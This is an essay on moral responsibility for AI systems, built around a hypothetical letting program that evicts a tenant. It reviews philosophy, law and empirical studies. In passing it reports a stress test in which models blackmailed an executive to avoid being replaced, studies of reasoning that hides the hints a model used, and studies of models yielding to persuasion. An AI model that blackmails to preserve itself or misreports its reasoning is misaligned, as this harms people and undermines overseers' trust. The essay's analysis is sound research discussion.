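A company may be at fault for releasing a harmful AI system, but people who say "the algorithm did it" blame the system itself. Capital was a poor candidate for this kind of blame, but an AI system is a better one. Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to run its flats. The agent reads tenants' messages, checks payments, orders repairs and sends eviction notices. One winter it evicts a tenant who stopped paying rent because her boiler had been broken for a month.

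This letting program is one organised thing, whereas capital is a process spread over countless firms. An engineer could list the program's parts: a language model, some instructions, a record of past messages, and the accounts it can use. It also represents its surroundings, sometimes wrongly. Its records may show that flat 6 owes two months' rent when the tenant has paid into an old account. If someone corrects the records, the program will act differently. The tenant can also ask for its reasons. If she writes that it is unfair to charge full rent for an unheated flat, the program may withdraw the notice or explain why it won't. In a market, by contrast, when Primark's customers object to how a dress was made, the factory learns only that demand has fallen.

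In these respects the program resembles a company. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) suggests that a company is a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. If a company can be at fault, he argues, then electronic hardware alone does not rule out fault in a machine. He also thinks it matters little that people built the machine, since parents do much to shape their children but aren't normally held responsible for what the children do as adults. List claims only that an AI system could qualify for blame, and in 2021 he thought existing ones did not.

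List acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with companies. A company can respond to moral reasons because some of the people in it can; someone on its ethics committee, for example, knows what it is like to be cold. The letting program has no people in it, so it would need some other way of understanding the tenant's complaint. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity, which is true but leaves open whether any machine has such a mechanism.

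### Moral agency without a mind

One way to avoid the question is to set a lower standard for agency. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) call something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They add that whether something meets this standard depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. A tenant who sees only messages may find the letting program adaptable, while an engineer who can read all its code may see only fixed rules.

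Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on what we can observe. Suppose we decide that no flat should go without heating for more than two days in winter. The program is morally good if all its actions respect such thresholds and evil if any of them breaks one. Nobody has to settle whether it has free will or a mind. They call this "mind-less morality", and accept that animals and organisations can also be moral agents in their sense.

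An inspector could use this standard to order the company to switch the program off after two cold nights. But Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility. On their account, an agent can be evil without being answerable for anything, so the tenant would have no more reason to resent the program than to resent a savage dog. To be fit for blame, the program has to meet Pettit's three conditions, on choice, judgment and control.

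### Whether a machine makes choices

The program seems to have faced a moral choice, since it could have offered the tenant a lower rent until the boiler was working. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), denies that any computer chooses in the way that morality requires. She takes five conditions from the philosophy of action: the agent has an internal state of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act"; its body moves; the internal state causes the movement; the movement has an effect; and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet all of these except the first.

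In Johnson's example, John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Johnson says that only John formed an intention to act, and that it came from his freedom. She thinks computers have no such freedom. Some computers are unpredictable, and programs that learn may do things their programmers don't understand, but she says we have no way of knowing whether this is like human freedom in the way that matters.

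That last point does not support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. If we can't know whether a machine's freedom resembles ours, we can't rule out that it does. She also admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, which makes it a hard standard to apply to anything.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) says an agent has free will if it pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, has more than one course of action open to it, and acts because of those beliefs and desires. To find out whether a system qualifies, he asks whether we need to assume all this to explain its behaviour well. The system need not be unpredictable or break the laws of nature. Judges don't require these things of people either. They distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, although both have physical causes.

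The letting program probably made a choice by List's standard. It could have taken either of two courses, and which one it took depended on its record of the arrears. But a chess program might also meet this standard, so meeting it does little to show that the letting program can be blamed.

Johnson's account is more persuasive about the people around the machine. She describes a child who steps on a landmine many years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson concludes that designer, user and artefact act together. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. Designers and users who can't predict what such a program will do are risking other people's safety, so their ignorance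 is a weak excuse.

All this applies to the letting program too, but unlike a landmine, the program can be given a reason to act differently, and a tenant who gives it one may change what it does. Blaming the program would also not clear its makers, just as blaming a company does not clear its directors.

### Whether it can judge right and wrong

Language models can discuss broken boilers, tenants' rights and why it is wrong to leave people in the cold. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which some users rated a model's moral advice as comparable to a human's or more trustworthy. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can read moral concepts from a model's internal activity, particularly in its middle layers, which is some evidence that models do more than choose suitable words. But the paper warns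 that these representations can be brittle, and it cites earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to suit whoever seemed to be asking.

A judge who understands a case should reach the same verdict regardless of its wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* tested this with everyday disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers made small changes to the wording, changed the point of view, or added slight persuasive cues, and compared the verdicts of four models. The verdicts were fairly stable when only the wording changed but highly sensitive to point of view. Some of this sensitivity can be justified, since people who tell their own story may leave things out. But if the facts are the same, a tenant's case should not become weaker because her neighbour describes it.

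Argument is a harder test, because a moral agent should sometimes change its mind. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) has models answer moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. It then reminds a model of its earlier answer and, in one condition, adds a short argument for a different position, such as one four points away. Comparing this condition with the reminder alone separates the effect of the argument from that of memory. The study also examines how often seven models switch sides as the balance of support and opposition around them changes.

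These are good measures of how easily a model changes its position, but worse measures of whether it responds to moral reasons. A language model wrote the arguments, on instructions to make a compelling case for whichever position the experimenters had chosen. A model that changed its position might have been open to good reasons or just easily swayed, and one that didn't might have been principled or unresponsive to argument. Telling these apart requires knowing which position is right. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) makes that comparison, on the principle that a reliable model must both resist misleading pressure and accept valid correction. It finds that models give way in both cases. If so, a tenant who persuades the letting program to withdraw its notice has weaker evidence that it responds to moral reasons, because the landlord's nephew might have persuaded it to send the notice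 again.

Together, these studies suggest that models meet the condition about judgment partly and unreliably. Some philosophers would say that models don't meet it at all, because nobody who has never felt anything can understand why cold or pain matters. Companies avoid this objection by relying on their members' feelings, which the letting program can't do. People born unable to feel pain can understand that it is wrong to hurt others, but they do feel fear and grief, so their case doesn't show that something with no feelings could understand this. Such a thing might be able to know which acts are wrong without understanding why anyone minds them.

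### Whether its judgment governs what it does

A person can know that an act is wrong and still do it out of weakness. Pettit's condition on control allows for this weakness but not for an inability to act on that knowledge, and it is difficult to tell the two apart in language models.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into questions that reveal which of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, someone puts first. They gave these and an ordinary values questionnaire to ten leading models and 55 people. The values the models claimed in the questionnaire correlated only weakly with the values their choices expressed, at 0.3, compared with 0.4 for people. One measure therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other for the models and 16% for the people.

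By this measure, models are only slightly less consistent than people, whom we continue to blame. The ten models also made almost identical choices in the scenarios, while some of the people made nearly opposite ones. However, choosing an answer to a question about someone else's problem is not really conduct. This limitation partly applies to *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) too, which compared six models' stated values with the actions they selected and found substantial gaps that varied by value, culture and topic.

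*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has a better design. It asks a model what would be right for someone in a given situation to do, then puts the model in that person's place, lets it act, and compares its action with its own answer. It also draws on evidence that models acquire a broad understanding of morality when they first learn from large amounts of text, but that their refusals depend on a mechanism that developers add later and that uses only a small part of this understanding. On this picture, models are better at judging what is right than at controlling what they do, and much of the shortfall in control comes from how their developers trained them.

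The best-known example is a stress test that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They gave 16 models the job of handling email at an invented company. In one version, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead with it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few alternatives, and the result may not hold for later models. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do grows sharply when they act as autonomous agents.

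The reasons a model gives may also not be the ones that led to its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. People misreport their reasons too, but if the letting program gives the tenant's arrears as its reason for evicting her, she can't yet be confident that this is true. List mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for a recorder like the one in an aircraft, which would help by letting investigators compare a machine's account of itself with what went on inside it.

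### An argument that optimisers cannot follow norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that better training could never close this gap. A courtroom recording and a witness may both produce the words "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth and can therefore break it. On Sarma's account, anything under such an obligation must be able to treat some limits as absolute, without weighing them against other goods, and to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score higher.

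Sarma holds that the usual way of training language models rules out both. Human raters compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a second program that gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the model to produce answers that score well. Suppose accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is usually worth 10. If an inaccurate answer would earn 101 points for pleasing the user, a model that maximises its score will give that answer. Honesty is then only a preference that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Such a model also cannot really stop, because a refusal is another output with its own score. Sarma thinks this explains why people can talk models out of their refusals, and why a longer list of principles or a bigger model would not help.

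The arithmetic is less decisive than it looks, because if pleasing a user is never worth more than 50 points, the model will never give up accuracy worth 100, and its limit will hold in practice. Sarma answers that the model would still be weighing accuracy against pleasure. This is a fair point about what honesty means, but many people who refuse to lie may also be weighing truth against other things and giving it far more weight.

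The argument depends most on Sarma's explicit assumption that maximising a score determines every step such a system takes. This describes training more than the finished model. In use, the model normally calculates which words are likely to come next from the settings that training left in it, without consulting the scoring program. Training pushed those settings towards higher scores, but not necessarily to the highest. The resulting settings could include a mechanism that halts when it detects a certain kind of wrong, just as they include mechanisms for grammar.

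Sarma makes much the same point in defence of human beings. Evolution favoured whoever left more offspring, but Sarma denies that this makes people maximisers of offspring. It gave them mechanisms that follow their own logic, including parts of the brain that can override an impulse. If optimisation could produce a conscience in humans, more argument is needed to show that it couldn't produce one in an AI system. Sarma might reply that training adjusts every setting in a model, whereas evolution leaves room for upbringing and reflection. But then we would have to look inside particular models to see what training had produced, and no proof about optimisation in general could settle the matter.

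Looking may not satisfy Sarma, who holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the capacity to stop but never that it has it. On this view, a model that refused to lie under any pressure would only be imitating that capacity better. By the same standard, nobody could establish that a stranger had a conscience. Sarma's argument is most useful as a warning against trusting a refusal just because it sounds principled, and the evidence on blackmail and persuasion supports that warning.

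Today's models seem closest to Strawson's small child, since they can often tell right from wrong, though pressure easily changes their judgments or conduct. But reproaching a child helps her become someone who can be fully responsible, while reproaching the letting program may change nothing after the conversation ends, unless it keeps a record or its developer trains it further.

### Punishing a machine

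The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007), an article about autonomous weapons. He argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. In his view, nothing we did to a machine would count as punishment, whether we switched it off, took it apart or reprogrammed it. If we built a machine that could suffer, we would also have to ask whether it was right to send it to war in our place.

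One reply is that blame does not require punishment. Sher's example was Nero, whom people can still blame although he died almost two thousand years ago. Sparrow's point about suffering matters mainly if blame is anger that seeks remorse, and on that view it is also doubtful that companies can be blamed.

List proposes that machines be held responsible for harm as companies are, with assets or insurance from which they could pay fines and compensation. Compensation would help the tenant who needs somewhere to stay. But a fine deters a company because the company has other uses for the money. If the letting program has no use for money beyond its task, a fine would probably make it less able to do that task without deterring it.

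Björnsson and Hess's account of a company's guilt suggests a better reply. A machine might have something that works like guilt if accepting a charge led it to make amends and act differently afterwards. The letting program could find the tenant another flat, pay for her hotel and check the heating before sending any more notices. If it changed because it had accepted her complaint, that would look somewhat like remorse, but if an engineer heard about the case and rewrote its instructions, the reform would be the engineer's rather than the program's.

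With an AI system, unlike a company, it can also be unclear whether to blame a single copy or the underlying model. The property company may be running a thousand copies of the same program, one for each building. Deleting the copy that sent the notice would do little if the other 999 would have sent it too. We might blame the model instead, but other firms may be using it to plan holidays. Human offenders don't have copies, so we have never had to decide which copy to punish.

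List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, considers the demand for a moral machine too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that responsibility can be transferred by agreement only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. List's second option also requires a legal representative, which some systems might not have.

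### Systems without owners or operators

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might create such a system under existing law. A woman forms a limited liability company, a business whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts. She writes an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, gives the company the program and some money, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and make contracts, but only the program directs it. Under a uniform law that several states have adopted, such a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that a carefully written agreement could prevent this, but other lawyers doubt that courts would uphold the arrangement.

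In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the American law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that companies controlled by a program would be well suited to crime, because they could not go to prison and would not fear death. He also doubted that governments would stop them. States and countries compete to register companies, so a founder turned away by one could try another. A state that tightened its rules alone might lose registration fees without preventing such companies from forming.

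Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are the closest things to these companies that American courts have dealt with. A DAO runs partly on rules written in software, and people who hold its digital tokens can vote on what it does. The founders of one trading platform handed it to a body later called the Ooki DAO, and one of them suggested that this would protect it from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO anyway. In 2023, after nobody appeared to defend it, a federal judge in California ruled that the DAO was a "person" that could break the law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close.

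The following year another judge in California considered a suit against the Lido DAO by an investor who had lost money on its tokens. The judge allowed the case to continue because Lido might be a general partnership, which the law presumes when people run a business for profit together without forming a company. Partners can be personally liable for the business's debts. Three investment firms, including Marc Andreessen's, had allegedly taken enough part in running Lido to count as partners. The ruling did not decide whether they had to pay. In both cases a court could look for the people behind the software, but Bayern's company might have no people behind it.

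Programs that handle money have so far had people behind them too. In 2024 Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, has had to manage its affairs because a chatbot cannot legally own anything. But a program that holds the password to a digital wallet can spend the money in it, whoever legally owns it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers, is still running years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They compare the program with a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it if nobody pays. Courts could treat the program as a person for this limited purpose and seize its money or its software.

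Leibo and his colleagues at Google DeepMind regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognize its place in the life of the local Māori people, without claiming that it was conscious. A society could make an AI system answerable for its contracts without letting it vote. They think the only question is which duties it would be useful to assign, since there is no hidden fact about what a person really is. They also want any such system to have a fixed address or registered identity, so that people know whom or what to sue.

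The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and features of the landscape. Legislators have good reason to be wary of granting personhood to AI, because a developer could make a dangerous program a separate legal person, leave it with almost no money, and tell victims to sue it. Personhood could also lead to claims to rights that nobody meant to grant.

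These laws may conflict with the pragmatic proposal less than they seem to. American prosecutors already bring cases against cash, cars and houses, and a court can seize a car without treating it as a person. A legislature could therefore allow victims to claim a program's money while refusing to call the program a person. The laws may also fail to prevent what LoPucki feared, because in Bayern's scheme the program only controls a company, and the company is already a legal person.

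Making something a legal person does not give it understanding. The ship can pay for a damaged pier, but the harbourmaster would be foolish to resent it. Likewise, people harmed by a memberless company with money and a simple trading program can claim compensation from it but cannot reasonably blame it. If the program could judge right and wrong and act on its judgment, they might blame it as well, even if it had no money, just as we can blame a penniless thief. If a program has neither assets nor understanding, it cannot compensate anyone or be blamed, and a court can only try to have it shut down.

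The woman who set up Bayern's company could still be at fault. She chose the program, decided how much money to leave and made sure nobody could overrule it. Resigning does not undo those choices, and if she resigned so that nobody would have to answer for the harm, she is more at fault.

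## Where the blame goes when a machine cannot bear it

Unlike the program in Bayern's company, an AI system normally has a developer, who builds it, a deployer, who uses it in a business, and an operator, who directs it day to day. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a system does harm and cannot itself bear the blame, the developer, deployer and operator are sometimes all innocent.

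Matthias was writing about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory, such as a lift that adapts to the habits of the people in its building. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means knowing enough about what it will do and being able to act on that knowledge.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
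3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

He called the result a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to warrant blame although no one fully meets the conditions for it. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility no longer covered them. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI that manages a power grid or a supply chain, and warns of a legal vacuum because legal responsibility depends on a human being's intent and control.

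The third premise is true of most machines, and today's language models meet the conditions for blame only partly and unreliably. The argument therefore depends mainly on its claims about people.

### Whether nobody is at fault

One reply to the first premise is that people can be responsible for things they no longer control. A drunk driver may be unable to stop in time, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. The same reasoning applies to the letting program that evicted a tenant whose boiler had broken. The property company may have had nobody watching when the program sent the notice in January, but it had decided earlier, perhaps in September, to let the program send notices that no one would read first. To be responsible, the company only needed to foresee that the program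 would sometimes evict the wrong people, not which tenants they would be.

Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen roughly what might follow. The American philosopher Manuel Vargas imagines a teenager who makes himself callous to be popular and, years later, dismisses his staff without noticing how cruel he is being. At fifteen he could hardly have foreseen this. Similarly, suppose the company had used the program only to book plumbers, and the program told one of them about a tenant's illness to make him come sooner. Even a careful company might once have failed to foresee that. The excuse weakens with time, however, because each documented incident makes the next of its kind easier to foresee. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a study of how jurors divide fault, mention databases and academic studies that document hundreds of AI incidents.

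The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because people can control things they cannot predict. A dog's owner doesn't know when it will lunge, but she can keep it on a lead. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) points out that officials can check whether a system works without understanding its inner workings. In the paper's example, a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, and a person can read the documents to check whether it has found them. The property company could have compared each notice with its bank statements in the same way. Sometimes nobody can check a result in time, as when a program trades shares in milliseconds, but somebody still chose to give a machine that task.

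Someone might also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever a military robot did. Such an agreement can settle who must explain and make amends, but it cannot make an officer guilty of a massacre that no one could have foreseen, just as paying for a vase their child broke does not make parents careless.

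The agreement may still prevent harm. People often accept a machine's advice without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. RAND reports that research participants did this less when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who must sign for a robot likewise has a reason to test it, and we can blame him if he signs without checking it.

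*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a mathematical account, related to tracing, of who is responsible for the gap itself. It counts someone as responsible for a harm if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did afterwards. Suppose two factories beside a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish. Factory A decides first. If it dumps its waste, the fish die and neither factory is responsible by this definition. B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped its own waste anyway. But if A had held back, only B could have killed the fish, and B would have been responsible if it had. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which the paper calls second-order responsibility.

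With three factories, there can be a gap at the second order too, and then one has to look to the third. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of n parties acts once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable, then someone is responsible at the nth order or lower. A deployer that lets a program evict people and gives no employee the power to stop it is in much the same position as factory A.

But this definition measures power rather than fault. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and broke his neck when a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to stop in time. Under the paper's definition, the uncle alone was responsible for the crash, because only he could have prevented it, by driving on. Few people would blame him for trying to obey the law.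 The proof shows that there is always someone whose choice we can examine, but that choice may have been reasonable.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), thinks the problem comes from treating responsibility as a single thing. We can take an act to express someone's character, ask someone for their reasons, or hold someone to account through sanctions, and when one of these is inappropriate, another may still be appropriate. The tenant can demand an explanation from the company and insist that engineers correct the program, even if nobody bore her any ill will. That may be most of what she needs, but correcting a program is close to training a dog, and a company that did nothing wrong doesn't admit fault by explaining what happened.

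In 2022, Peter Königs raised two other doubts about responsibility gaps. He asked those who believe in them to say more exactly when they occur and why they matter. The first request is hard to meet because unpredictability isn't enough to create a gap. A man who lets off fireworks in a crowded street can't predict where each rocket will land, but nobody thinks this excuses him.

An invented case helps with the second. A hundred letting officers wrongly evict 40 tenants a year, 30 through carelessness and 10 through honest mistakes. A program replaces them and wrongly evicts 20 a year, 5 because the company skipped a test and 15 because of faults that no reasonable test would have caught. The number of victims with nobody to blame rises from 10 to 15, but half as many people lose their homes. Most tenants would presumably prefer the program. Companies that stopped testing because they expected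 to escape blame would be a greater worry, but they would be at fault for not testing, so there would be no gap.

Insurance can compensate victims without anyone being at fault. But many people also want whoever did a wrong to suffer for it. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that this wish may have no proper target if a machine did the harm and the people behind it were at most slightly careless. He feared that the public would then find a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law.

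Research by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, published in 2021, suggests that people do want to punish machines. Participants in two studies of more than 3,500 people wanted to punish automated agents, even though they attributed no mental states to the machines and doubted that punishment would deter them or achieve retribution. This desire resembles a motorist's urge to kick a car that won't start, and it is not evidence that the machine or its maker deserves punishment.

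### The people behind the machine

People can also conclude that nobody is at fault when in fact several people are. The American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, some of whom died. Its software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out physical safeguards used in an earlier model, tested the software poorly, and assured a hospital that an overdose was impossible.

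When many people are involved in an accident, the person nearest to it may have decided nothing, while those who made the decisions may each have contributed only a little. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about governments. She listed three more obstacles to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim the rights of owners while disclaiming liability for what their products do. The last position is awkward because the companies' claim to the profits rests on owning the product.

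A harm with several contributors need not leave a gap in responsibility. If each factory on the river has 10 kg of waste instead of 20, the fish die only if both dump it, so either could have saved them and both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility, and note that it can lead to a "circle of blame" in which each factory points to the other. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) begins with a similar situation at an imaginary bank, where a lending team of an employee and an AI model has been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists that she followed the workflow, and the vendor says that its model only made recommendations. Both statements could be true and both parties could still be at fault, because one party's guilt does not clear the other.

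People sometimes agree on a culprit but choose the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators.

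Operators can be at fault too, for instance if they sleep through a shift. Whether they are depends on whether they had the information, time and authority to do better. If a company requires a clerk to approve 500 of a program's decisions an hour, she has about seven seconds for each, and her signature mainly gives the company someone to blame.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call what such a company is doing agency laundering. It means obscuring one's own responsibility by getting a technology or process to take some action, and then letting it stop others from demanding an account of the results. In one of their cases, schools use an algorithm to evaluate teachers. A school district that dismisses a teacher for her low score has chosen to rely on the score. But if neither she nor the district can see how the program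 arrived at it, she has nobody to dispute it with.

Agency laundering is a separate wrong from the harm it covers up. A landlord who lets a carelessly built program evict his tenants has already wronged them. If he then says that the algorithm decided, he also withholds the answer he owes them.

Schmitz and Bryson describe a related danger in government offices: the ethics sink, a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat something, such as a program, as a moral agent. An official may think the program has answered for refusing someone a benefit, when no person has. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how people choose to design the technology and the office, and that AI does not make them inevitable. They therefore consider an institution negligent if it leaves room for one. They want offices to keep clear lines of human accountability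 and make sure staff can check whether a system is working correctly.

They also argue that no digital system can be a moral agent, because an engineer can delete a program's aversion to a penalty at any time. Like Sparrow's objection, this argument is more about punishing programs than about whether they can be at fault. The warning about ethics sinks doesn't depend on it, because even if a program could be at fault, its owners could use it to avoid blame, as managers sometimes use a company.

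### Mock jurors who could not blame the machine

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they cannot assign it to an AI system. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another, an AI system revealed a confidential manuscript. Participants divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the deployer, the person using the AI, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

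Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Three of them started with the same division of fault in the manuscript case but revised it differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
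| Third participant, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. The second divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to the blame they already had. The third gave the deployer less blame than when the AI could also be blamed. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share goes to the victim or the user. If the deployer should take the whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had faulted the AI (73%). If dividing it proportionally is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

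The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so people may have made some of these changes anyway. A leak also isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who first blamed the AI for deleting files without asking might decide on reflection that the user should have supervised it.

Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely than others to blame the AI in the cases. Some seem to have applied the legal test of reasonable care to the AI as they would to a person. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone first.

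In the last round, some participants learned rules under which a small change in the percentages could decide who had to pay, or whether the victim received anything. Only 10 of 258 moved their verdicts across such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who did not learn the rules. Those who crossed a threshold either cited the facts of the case or gave no reason, and none mentioned the money. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, and repeated the reasons he had given for 50%.

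### Who gave the order and who carried it out

The mock jurors judged cases in which the AI's role was fixed, but Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied it in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. People in Britain and the United States read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts, then rated how much a human user and an AI system were to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The table combines two experiments with about 160 people each.

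| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks the AI for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the human to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks the human for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Whoever chose the crime usually received more of the blame. The blame barely changed when the AI also chose the goal, even though it then wanted money to gain power over society. But participants blamed an AI less than a human for carrying out the same order to hack, with ratings of 47 and 87. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people assume a human could have refused.

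Another experiment, also with about 160 people, added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had not run the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions. Including the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. The drop was clearest when the user had asked only for money, even though that scenario now included the detail that he had left the AI unsupervised.

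The last experiment gives a good reason not to treat such ratings as a guide to what people deserve. It repeated the story of the user who asks for money, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame rating fell from 50 to 28. Different people judged the two versions, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the user made the same request in both versions, and describing the AI in more detail does not make the user less guilty.

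Experiments of this kind can show which features of a story raise or lower blame, which would help a company draft a statement after an accident. More ratings won't settle whether those features ought to matter, because that is a moral question. If most people blame a clerk who had seven seconds to check a decision, we have learned that she needs protection from unfair blame, but not that she was careless.

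Lima and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the kind of responsibility in question. In two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each, participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task, but gave the human more responsibility of other kinds, including for what happens in future. In three later studies of 1,153 people in all, participants blamed designers and users more when they thought a system unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. That depended instead on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response. So when a third of mock jurors find an AI at fault and the rest don't, they may agree about the facts but disagree about whether one can blame a machine.

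Working with a machine can also increase the blame a person receives. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* summarises the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility*, in which people judged harmful mistakes by teams of two. They held a human more responsible when paired with an AI than with another human, even when they were judging themselves. The researchers suggest that people see the AI as constrained and therefore assume that the human had the discretion.

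This is compatible with Carro and Lagnado's results, because their stories said outright that the AI had chosen the crime, while the teams' stories left it unclear who had decided what. It also supports Elish's worry about operators. Accounting Today mentions another paper in which people blamed a human more for an AI's mistakes merely because a manual mode existed. A manual switch can make an accident look preventable even when nobody had time to reach it.

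### Blame in the workplace

What a company calls a machine may affect how carefully people check its work. In an experiment described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which collected 813 reliable responses, managers and executives had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. They were told that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The label made little difference for most managers. But about 23% worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers in this group caught about 16% fewer errors when they thought the author was an AI employee rather than a tool. They also shifted accountability from themselves to the AI.

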